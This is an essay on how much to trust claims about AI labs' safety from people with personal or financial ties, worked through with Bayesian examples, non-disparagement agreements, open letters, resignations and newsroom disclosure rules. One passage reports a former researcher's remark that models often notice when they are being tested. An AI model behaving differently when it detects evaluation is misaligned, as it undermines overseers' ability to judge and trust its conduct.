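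In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read a strong, weak or very weak argument for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or the same spam address, and then reported their own beliefs. The source clearly affected belief only for the weak argument, which relied on endorsements from athletes. Even when the strong argument came from the watchdog, the average belief was 7.6 out of 10. The students may not have fully trusted the watchdog, or they may just have been reluctant to use the end of the scale. Neither experiment involved a friend or an employee, so they don't show whether people discount claims by the right amount for personal ties.

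### Where the rates could come from

Goldman asked how someone with no expertise can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each one, what people qualified to judge the two experts think of them, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman argued that a novice should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one if there is excellent evidence of the second expert's bias, no evidence that the first is biased, and nothing else to choose between them. People who make claims about AI companies usually differ in other ways too. For example, the one with personal ties may know more. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will probably get the same bias again.

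He thought track records might be the best evidence of the five. A novice who could already mark an expert's answers would not need the expert, but some answers become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

A reader could estimate how often the writer calls troublesome models safe by collecting the writer's past verdicts on new models and waiting to see which models caused trouble. If the writer had called 12 of 20 troublesome models safe, 60 per cent would be a fair estimate. In practice there might be only five such models, three of which the writer had called safe. That is also 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be almost anything between 15 and 95 per cent, and the reader's confidence after hearing "safe" could be anywhere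 from 50 to 86 per cent. Most speakers with personal ties have published fewer verdicts than that, so a reader will usually have to guess the rate and should try a high guess and a low one.

Capability forecasts are much easier to check than safety claims, and the ones Todd scored support a small discount for company leaders' short-term predictions about what models will do. The benchmark figures behind that scoring are public. A "safe" verdict can look right for years because nobody happened to misuse the model, so a good record on safety may partly be luck.

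A record of gloomy predictions needs checking in the same way. A critic who calls every new model dangerous will have warned about each one that caused harm, so the reader also has to count the models the critic warned about that turned out fine.

### When several people say the same thing

Suppose five writers, each with a friend at the lab, all say the model is safe. If they reached that view separately, the reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. Five ratios of about 1.58 multiply to 9.95, which raises the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to 91 per cent, a larger increase than a single good witness would produce.

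But all five may have heard it from the same engineer. They would then have a *common source*, and their five reports would count as one piece of evidence. The ratio would still be 1.58, and the reader should stay at 61 per cent.

Goldman proved the general point with Bayes' theorem. When a second person agrees with the first, the reader should multiply the first person's ratio by another:

*chance the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the second agrees if it is false*

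Once one person has made a claim, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so both chances are 100 per cent, their ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Someone who passes on 80 per cent of what a friend says, whether true or false, also has a ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

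A second person's agreement can add evidence in two ways. They may have separate access to the facts, like another eyewitness, or they may look for flaws in the first person's reasons and agree only after finding none. So five people who heard the same engineer do add some evidence if some of them asked hard questions and would have said so if the answers were bad.

Usually the reader doesn't know how the five reached their view. Suppose it is equally likely that they judged separately and that they all repeated one source. The steps are:

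1. If the model is safe, five separate writers all say "safe" with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.774. Five repeaters do so with probability 0.95. The average is 0.862.
2. If the model is unsafe, five separate writers all say "safe" with probability 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.078. Five repeaters do so with probability 0.6. The average is 0.339.
3. The ratio is 0.862 ÷ 0.339, or 2.54, which gives about 72 per cent.

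That is lower than 76 per cent, the midpoint between 61 and 91, because unanimous agreement is a sign of a common source. Separate witnesses often differ in a way that people repeating one source can't. After five identical verdicts, the reader should think it about 65 per cent likely that they all came from one source.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that readers could assume witnesses were independent unless they had reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often learn from the same few others. His reply applies even more strongly to AI safety, a small field where colleagues also share houses and funders.

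In October 2025, for example, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). These are hard questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim, according to The Decoder, so anyone following them would have seen several well-qualified people agree.

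eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the claim back to a modest post. The mathematician Mark Sellke then said, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil described them as having been open for decades. Each person relied on the one before, so they were not separate witnesses, and the claim grew stronger without any new evidence.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". He had an interest in saying so because he heads Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI, but readers didn't have to rely on his opinion or Bloom's, because they could check the papers. OpenAI staff deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

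The number of people making a claim is less useful than the number of separate sources it came from. A reader can ask each person how they know and who told them. If the answers lead back to the same person, the reader should count them as one source and ask what ties that person has to the company.

### Is this just an ad hominem?

One objection to discounting at all is that a claim is true or false whoever makes it, so the writer's friendships seem irrelevant. Logic textbooks warn against attacking the person instead of the claim (an *ad hominem* argument) and against judging a claim by where it came from (the *genetic fallacy*).

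The objection holds for arguments but not for testimony. Suppose the writer says, "I've talked to people at the lab, and they tested this model thoroughly." The reader's only reason to believe this is that the writer says so. How far to believe it depends on what the writer knows and how likely the writer would be to say it even if it were false. The friendship affects both, so mentioning it is not a fallacy.

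Now suppose the writer argues: "The lab's policy requires an outside review before any release. The review is on the reviewer's website, dated 3 March. The model came out on 20 March. So the lab kept to its policy." Once a reader has looked up the policy and both dates and seen that the conclusion follows, the friendship makes no difference. It would be a fallacy to reject the argument because of the friendship, or to accept it because the writer seemed independent.

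*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn) treats the ad hominem as a question about how reliable a source is, whereas much earlier research judged it by the stage of a discussion at which someone used it. The two approaches can give different answers. Interrupting a speaker to announce whom they are married to may be unfair in a debate, but the marriage may still be relevant to someone deciding afterwards what to believe. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) also gives trust a place in evaluating arguments from expert opinion.

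Most articles mix reasoning that readers can check with claims they have to take on trust. A writer may reason soundly from a premise that only a friend at the lab could confirm. The discount applies to that premise and to whatever depends on it.

How much to discount a claim also depends on how much the reader can check. Goldman points out that novices can't assess much of what experts say in support of a view. A specialist may be able to check every step of a technical argument about a model's internal workings, but everyone else has to take the steps on trust, as testimony. For those readers, the arguer's tie to the company matters until a specialist without the tie has checked the argument. A novice can still learn something from a debate. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first side has greater expertise, though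 practised debaters can fake it.

Sound arguments can still be a one-sided selection, so the friendship remains a good reason to go and read a critic.

### Common errors

People often count the tie twice. A reader who learns that the writer has a friend at the lab might cut the prior from 50 to 30 per cent, because "of course the lab's friends would say that", and then also use the discounted ratio of 1.58. That gives 40 per cent, so the reader now thinks the model less likely to be safe than before anyone vouched for it, although the only new evidence was mildly favourable. The tie should change only the ratio. Likewise, if the reader's guess of 60 per cent already allows for the possibility that the friend misled the writer, the reader shouldn't discount again for the friend's own loyalty.

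A less obvious form of double counting is when readers count their own opinion of a lab twice. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people trust a source less after it makes a claim they did not expect, and also give more weight to claims from sources they trust. Each adjustment can be sensible. But a reader who already dislikes a lab will be surprised by praise for it, trust the writer less because of it, and may then treat that low trust as a new reason to reject the praise, even though it came from the reader's dislike of the lab.

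Another mistake is to treat a discounted claim as evidence of the opposite. A personal tie usually pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, where the claim isn't evidence either way. For "safe" to be evidence of danger, the ratio would have to fall below 1, meaning the speaker says it more often about unsafe models than about safe ones. A loyal friend who praises everything says it equally often about both, but a consistent liar would say it more often about unsafe models, and so might a company that issued assurances only when it had something to hide.

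Predictions about mathematics show how badly this mistake could have misled readers. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress there. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Whatever Marcus's reasons were, a reader who concluded that the forecast was false because Schmidt had made money from technology would have been wrong, and it would have been safer to ignore the forecast.

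Many readers discount only the people they dislike. Suppose an employee of a rival lab calls the model unsafe, and is as biased against the lab as the writer is in its favour. This employee would call 95 out of 100 unsafe models unsafe, but also 60 out of 100 safe ones. On its own, the warning should lower the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 39 per cent. Combined with the writer's praise, it leaves the chance at 50 per cent, because the two statements cancel out.

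A reader who discounts the writer but treats the rival's employee as neutral will arrive at 28 per cent and feel fair-minded for having allowed for bias. Readers can guard against this by writing down both rates for each speaker after learning about their ties but before reading what they say about the model.

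## Reading silence, resignations and criticism

The calculations so far started from something a person said, but a tie also affects whether people speak at all. If the hypothetical writer had heard about worrying test results and kept quiet to protect the friend, readers would have no statement to discount.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, used a coin to explain the general problem in a 2007 essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin is equally likely to favour heads by two to one or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they picked those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

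The same true statement can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. When someone close to the lab describes three safety tests that went well, it helps to ask how many tests there were and why the speaker picked those three.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a lab is 50 per cent likely to be safe, and that a friend of the lab's staff would publicly criticise an unsafe lab 10 per cent of the time and a safe one 2 per cent of the time. The friend would stay silent about 90 of 100 unsafe labs and 98 of 100 safe ones. If the friend says nothing, the reader's confidence that the lab is safe should rise to 98 ÷ 188, or 52 per cent.

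An outsider might criticise a lab 60 per cent of the time if it is unsafe and 10 per cent if it is safe. Given 100 labs of each kind, the outsider would stay silent about 40 unsafe labs and 90 safe ones, so their silence raises the reader's confidence that a lab is safe to 90 ÷ 130, or 69 per cent. These rates are invented, but the friend's silence will be weak evidence of safety whenever friends rarely criticise.

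Criticism from either person would sharply lower the reader's confidence, to 17 per cent if it came from the friend and 14 per cent if it came from the outsider. But the friend hardly ever criticises the lab, so a reader who follows only the lab's friends will usually hear no criticism and learn almost nothing from its absence.

About ten silent friends, each deciding independently whether to speak, would provide as much evidence as one silent outsider. Friends in the same circle rarely decide independently, because they may all depend on the same funder or want to protect the same person. An outsider's silence isn't evidence either if they have never looked at the lab's testing, since they would say nothing whether the testing was good or bad.

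### Why people keep quiet

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to say nothing critical. That month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity had made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

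Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. People sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. Within days OpenAI said it would remove the term from its exit papers and began releasing former staff from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

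OpenAI didn't need to carry out the threat for it to work. Readers can therefore infer very little from the silence or mild remarks of people who left before May 2024. Readers at the time could not have known this, because the agreement was secret.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up contract clauses that bar criticism about risks, and to let staff go public when internal channels fail. Six of them withheld their names, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI. A California law passed in 2025 now protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It mainly covers people whose job is to manage those dangers, and it doesn't give them a general right to talk to journalists.

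Anthropic had used similar clauses. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, some of its severance agreements contained hidden non-disparagement terms, which it gave up only after the criticism of OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder said publicly in 2024 that some past agreements had been unclear. The critique calls this "a straightforward lie" and cites former employees who say the terms were explicit. The text of the agreements could settle that dispute, so a copy of one would be better evidence than more opinions about the co-founder's honesty.

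Contracts are only one reason for silence. Some people think they can do more good by arguing inside the company, and others want to keep their access to its models. Non-profits may also worry about losing donors.

Sincere belief in the company can also keep people quiet. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, argues that anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Such a person might see even accurate public criticism as harmful, because it could help a company they trust less.

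Some employees speak up while keeping their jobs. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called racing towards self-improving AI risky, according to Fortune (2026).

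Hubinger's statement is good evidence because few senior employees would want to make it about their own employer. If people can say such things and stay, his colleagues' silence is a slightly better sign that they aren't worried. But a senior researcher whom the company especially wants to keep can probably speak more freely than someone hired last month.

### When nearly everyone signs

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. Altman returned that week, and most of the board left.

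The letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to leave was strong evidence that they might do so, but much weaker evidence that the board was wrong about Altman. Most of the signatories hadn't seen his dealings with the board, and the board had told them little about its reasons. They also shared a large financial interest, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft's offer of jobs made it less risky to threaten to leave.

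Many of the employees who signed surely also liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. But they would probably have signed whether or not he had been candid. Suppose each employee had a 97 per cent chance of signing if he had been candid and a 93 per cent chance if he hadn't. One signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Multiplying the ratios for 700 signatures would give odds of more than six trillion to one in Altman's favour, which is absurd. The employees had the same financial interest, the same information and the same pressure from colleagues, so their signatures were closer to one piece of evidence than to 700.

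The motives of the few who didn't sign are unclear too. Some may have doubted Altman, while others may have been on holiday or disliked signing letters. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, did sign, and said he regretted his part in it. He may really have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to save the company from collapse.

In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that called on the government to slow automated AI development. A slowdown would probably cost most of them money, so their signatures are better evidence of what they believe than the 2023 signatures were. They may still share an interest, because leading companies could benefit from rules that also slow their challengers.

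### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement deserves the same scrutiny as a letter of praise from Anthropic's friends, starting with its wording.

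The first charge is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Anyone can check the warning, because the company has published it many times. Whether Anthropic is racing is partly a matter of interpretation. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports the centre's claim that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Investors' documents can confirm or refute that claim, regardless of who makes it.

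The signatories also write that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them by dropping its unilateral commitment to pause, but "quietly" is less fair, since Karnofsky published a long defence of the new policy. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", while the centre's announcement accuses it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A company could do both, but each accusation needs its own evidence. Lobbying records and letters to lawmakers can show what Anthropic asked for, but not whether its motives were selfish.

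The statement depends most on the word "safe", which is also the hardest part to check. A safe AI company might be one whose products don't hurt people, one that is more careful than its rivals, or one that refuses to build dangerous systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of any company. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for existential safety. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement. Their signatures are consistent with the index, because the most careful company in an industry can still be too dangerous, but a reader who sees only the statement might assume that OpenAI scored better than Anthropic.

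Many of the signatories have an interest in how people see Anthropic:

| Signatories | Possible interest |
|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of River AI and xAI | Other AI companies may compete with Anthropic for staff, investors or customers |
| Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital | Their businesses benefit from openly shared software or models, while Anthropic keeps its best models closed |
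| Guillaume Verdon of Extropic and George Hotz of the tiny corp | Their companies develop AI hardware and could lose from limits on AI |
| Leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and similar groups | They campaign for limits, and a prominent dispute can bring them supporters and donations |
| Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild and Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained | They defend writers' and artists' rights in disputes with AI companies over training data |
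| Oliver Hart, Peter Scholze and other academics | They have no obvious commercial stake, but their fields give most of them little special knowledge of Anthropic's safety work |

None of these interests makes a charge false, but readers still need to discount each signature for the signer's ties, as usual. The organiser's ties matter too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity. This removed most of the financial tie but not the personal one. The centre has also received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose leaders had close ties to Anthropic, so its interests don't all favour the same company.

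Hendrycks told Constantin that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Their disagreement makes it less likely that a single funder or friendship explains the signatures. It is weaker support for the statement itself, because people can endorse the same sentence for opposite reasons. Verdon wants AI to advance as fast as possible, while the leaders of PauseAI want it to stop. They can agree that Anthropic is seeking too much power and still disagree about what a safe company would do.

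In November Hendrycks also claimed that some safety groups privately backed the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. The claim is plausible, since many safety groups depend on Anthropic's friends or hope for donations from its staff. Hendrycks would know what people had told him, but he also had a reason to believe them, because hidden support makes the statement look stronger and gives a flattering explanation for the missing signatures.

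The statement's website names about 90 people. None lists METR, Redwood Research or Epoch AI as an affiliation, but leaders of MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI are among them. This fits Hendrycks's explanation, because groups that work with AI companies have more to lose, but it fits other explanations equally well. An evaluator might refuse to sign any verdict on a company it inspects, and some groups may think the statement is wrong or badly worded.

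A public denial would settle little, since a group afraid of losing money would also have a reason to deny it. An anonymous survey of the groups, run by someone both sides trust, would be more useful. It could ask whether they agree with each charge, whether anyone had invited them to sign, and why they declined. Hendrycks could help by saying how many groups he meant and how many he had asked, since five would be striking out of six but not out of a hundred.

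In response to safety critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This doesn't answer the specific charges, but a fairly general reply at that moment is weak evidence that Anthropic had no better one, because American securities rules restrict what companies say while they are selling shares to the public, and lawyers tend to interpret those rules cautiously.

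### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He had been there for four months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Staff get no vested equity until they have stayed for six months, so he left with none. But he still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

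Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is true, and giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said. His OpenAI stake complicates this slightly, because it could gain value if customers and investors left Anthropic for OpenAI. But it would probably lose value if governments slowed the whole industry, as he wants. His call for a general slowdown is therefore more clearly against his financial interest than his criticism of Anthropic is.

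He also gained publicity. His resignation post had more than 115 million views when Mills wrote about it, and he has since spoken at Stanford and at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. That attention helps someone who wants to campaign about AI, as does a dramatic account of why they left. Even so, most people would not give up a well-paid job and valuable equity for an uncertain career as a campaigner.

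Coxon's sincerity doesn't show how much he knows. He told Mills that models often notice when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. He was in a good position to see that, and AI companies have published similar findings. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. That fear is reasonable, but his inside view is less useful for predicting what the company will do than for reporting what he saw.

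By November he was making a stronger claim, telling an audience at Stanford that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to stop their employees from leaving in large numbers. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports this remark and his proposal that no more than 5 per cent of AI computing should go to training. Readers can judge the proposal on its merits. The remark, however, concerns the motives of many executives at several companies, and a researcher who had left two months earlier could have seen only part of the evidence. Anthropic's own account is no easier to check. Its spokesperson had responded to the resignation by citing "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

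Coxon makes the opposite mistake about people he disagrees with. He said Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks "only say things that benefit their stock price". Their financial interests are good reasons to check their claims, just as Coxon's OpenAI equity is a reason to check his, but those interests don't show that Huang or Sacks is insincere.

### Was Coxon part of a campaign?

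Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleges that Coxon's resignation and the letter *Pacing the Frontier* were part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. He traces links between effective altruist funders and the non-profits that supported the letter. Wang wrote for the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper that the technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987. That tie is old, so it is probably a reason to discount Wang's claims only slightly.

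Wang's links show that many advocates of a slowdown know one another and share funders, but not that anyone planned the resignation. People with the same beliefs and friends would probably respond to the same events at about the same time even without a plan. A contract, payments or messages about the date of the resignation would be better evidence of a plan.

The links are also weaker evidence of Anthropic's role than they may seem. Wang points out that Steven Adler, one of the people behind *Pacing the Frontier*, gave money to a political group funded mainly by money that can be traced to Anthropic. But Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He is very unlikely to have been speaking for the company when he said that, even if they share some political aims.

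The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon had links to effective altruism before he worked in AI, though Goertzel admits that one detail is "online gossip". Goertzel has long worked on building human-level AI, so he has his own reasons to oppose people who want it stopped. He still grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

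His best point is that if Coxon already feared AI before joining an AI company, Coxon's alarm on leaving is weaker evidence that the work itself would frighten a neutral person. Coxon may still have learned something inside. He had worked in the industry for years before he quit, so something changed, whether the models, the companies or his own tolerance for the risk. What he wrote or told friends before joining could help show which.

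Pirate Wires, a technology publication, made a more specific accusation in a post headed *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Citing unnamed sources, it alleged that a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety figures had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. If that is right, readers should trust Coxon less when he describes how he came to speak out. It would have almost no bearing on whether AI models notice tests, just as a company's use of a public relations firm isn't proof that its products don't work.

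### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November, describes leaving about three months earlier, partly because Zarkesh doubted that Anthropic made the world better. Zarkesh had begun to question the company's effects while working there, but did not appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

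The letter describes how that reasoning can work. Anthropic justifies building powerful models partly by saying that other companies can't be trusted to lead, so people who work there have a reason to keep thinking badly of those companies. If an employee starts to trust OpenAI more, their work becomes harder to defend. Zarkesh found this especially painful for people who think of themselves as altruists, and thought the bias was hard to notice among intelligent colleagues who shared it.

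This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning well, and it comes from someone who could watch it happen. But people can't judge their own past bias very accurately. In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with journalists, employees of other labs and people in AI safety. These conversations could have corrected a slanted view or replaced it with another. Someone who has given up a job also has a reason to remember their doubts and forget what seemed convincing at the time.

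The letter is more believable because it contains praise for Anthropic and doubt about OpenAI's motives, and a writer who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to include either. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with sincere founders, useful safety research and recent sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run. Zarkesh also praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which might help companies agree on a slower pace, but adds that OpenAI may expect such a system to favour it.

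The letter still mixes first-hand knowledge with history and judgement. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic once had a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. This is only weak evidence for the disputed assurances about Claude 3, because Zarkesh arrived seven months after that model came out and may have learned about the earlier strategy from colleagues. Whether Anthropic sped up the race overall is an even larger question, which depends on what other companies would have done without Anthropic.

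Readers should also ask whether Zarkesh still owns Anthropic shares. Someone who stayed for nearly two years could have earned a substantial number, and criticising the company a week after its listing would then be against their financial interest. A new job at a rival, however, would give them an incentive to criticise Anthropic.

### Why leavers are not a random sample

Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. Low turnover may mean that staff are happy with how the company behaves. It may also mean that they are waiting for equity to vest, or that they believe the next year is the most important time to be there.

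People who leave and then speak publicly are even less typical. Suppose 200 people leave a company in a year and 20 of them are worried about safety. If half of the worried ones speak out and four of the other 180 publicly praise the company, the public will hear from ten critics and four admirers. More than two-thirds of the people speaking would be worried, compared with one in ten of everyone who left. Journalists will probably widen the gap, because a researcher who quits in alarm is a better story than one who quits for family reasons.

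The people who remain are also a selected group. Every worried person who leaves makes the remaining staff look more confident, even if nobody has changed their mind and the company is no safer. A survey of current employees would miss the people who left. Researchers could learn more by contacting everyone who had left over a few years, promising them anonymity, and asking what they had seen as well as how they felt about it. If the company released everyone from non-disparagement terms, a failure to reply would be slightly more informative.

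If public criticism by current and former Anthropic staff rises sharply once many of them can sell their shares in spring 2027, some of them had probably been holding back criticism for financial reasons. The evidence will be hard to interpret, because newly rich people leave jobs for many reasons, and one well-publicised resignation can encourage others.

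## Reporting on a company when the writer has a tie to it

Journalists who cover resignations and open letters may have ties of their own. Suppose a writer whose close friend works at an AI lab wants to publish an article about the lab's new model. Readers may forgive the friendship if the writer discloses it. If they learn of it from somebody else, they will probably start to doubt the writer's earlier articles too, including the accurate ones.

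### Four ways to handle a tie

The writer can disclose the friendship, keep the friend out of the reporting, step aside from some stories (*recusal*), or hand the whole subject to a colleague.

Disclosure is the least burdensome option. It keeps a knowledgeable writer on the subject and lets readers decide how much to discount what the writer says. But readers may have no idea how much to discount it, and the writer may stop worrying about bias once the disclosure is in print. Disclosure can also intrude on the friend's privacy, which is one reason Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of its staff's relationships.

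A writer who keeps a friend at the company out of the reporting doesn't quote them, ask them for tips or check facts with them. This protects the friend's job as well as the article. But the writer loses the knowledge that made the tie useful and still feels loyal to the friend. Close friends also find the rule hard to keep perfectly, because a friend who arrives at dinner exhausted and angry has revealed something about their week at work without breaking any confidence.

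Recusal works best when the writer can clearly define which stories to avoid, such as those about the friend's own team. Avoiding all stories about the company is less effective than it looks, because a writer who never mentions the company can still help it by being hard on its rivals. The colleague who takes over may also go easy on the company out of consideration for the writer, as the Swedish grant reviewers may have done for applicants linked to someone else on the committee.

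Giving the subject to another reporter removes the conflict almost completely. A large newspaper with several AI reporters can do this, but a one-person newsletter can't. Reporters also take years to learn a technical subject and find sources, and in the Bay Area the replacement may have friends at AI companies too. An editor who barred everyone with such a friend might be left with reporters who know very little about AI.

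### Rules in newsroom codes

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists in its code of ethics to "avoid conflicts of interest, real or perceived" and to "disclose unavoidable conflicts." The code is voluntary and has no separate rule for partners or friends. A writer can hardly avoid having a friend at an AI lab, so the rule calls for disclosing the friendship, but the writer can avoid reviewing that friend's work.

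The New York Times handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, bars staff from writing or editing articles about people to whom they are "related by blood or marriage", or with whom they have a close personal relationship. Staff who grow close to someone who might appear in their coverage must tell an editor responsible for standards. That editor may decide that nothing more is necessary, take the journalist off certain stories or change their beat. The handbook also warns that a relative's career can create a conflict, as when a business reporter has a brother or daughter in a prominent job on Wall Street.

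Reuters tells its journalists to "always reveal a conflict of interest to a manager". The Associated Press asks staff to tell a manager if a spouse or anyone else in their household is involved in political causes. Both agencies involve a manager because someone other than the journalist is better placed to judge how the tie might affect an article.

These rules are strictest about writing on the relative or friend in person. They leave more room for judgement about that person's employer, which is the usual problem with AI companies. The following minimums are a reasonable way to fill the gap, though no code sets them out in this form:

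| Writer's tie | Minimum for a news article or column about the company |
|---|---|
| Acquaintance at the company | Tell an editor if the acquaintance is a source |
| Close friend or housemate there | Disclose it, keep the friend out of the reporting, and recuse from stories about the friend's work |
| Partner or close relative there | All of the above, and let someone else decide whether the writer may cover the company's conduct, finances or safety record |
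| The writer's own equity in the company | Sell it or hand over the subject |
| Recent grant from one of its shareholders | Disclose the grant and the shareholding together |

### What disclosure does to speakers and listeners

Disclosure is common partly because it seems harmless. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar up close gave each guesser a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some guessers learned that their adviser wanted a high guess.

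| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The guessers did react to the disclosure, going about $6 below the advisers' suggestions instead of $3.35. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses were still $1.33 higher than without disclosure, and the advisers made more money as a result.

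Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel less guilty about slanted advice once they have warned people, as if the warning had shifted the responsibility. The second explanation is more worrying for journalists, who seldom set out to mislead. A writer who discloses at the top of an article that a close friend works at the lab may then feel entitled to cover it a little more kindly.

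Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend one of two lotteries. The advisers stood to gain if people chose the worse one. When the advisers disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have hurt the adviser, or implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could choose in private, and when they could change their minds later.

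Newsletter readers probably feel little of this pressure because they decide in private. Someone may feel a lot of it when a friend says over dinner, "I have shares in the company, but you really should take the job there." The sensible response is to thank the friend and wait a week before deciding.

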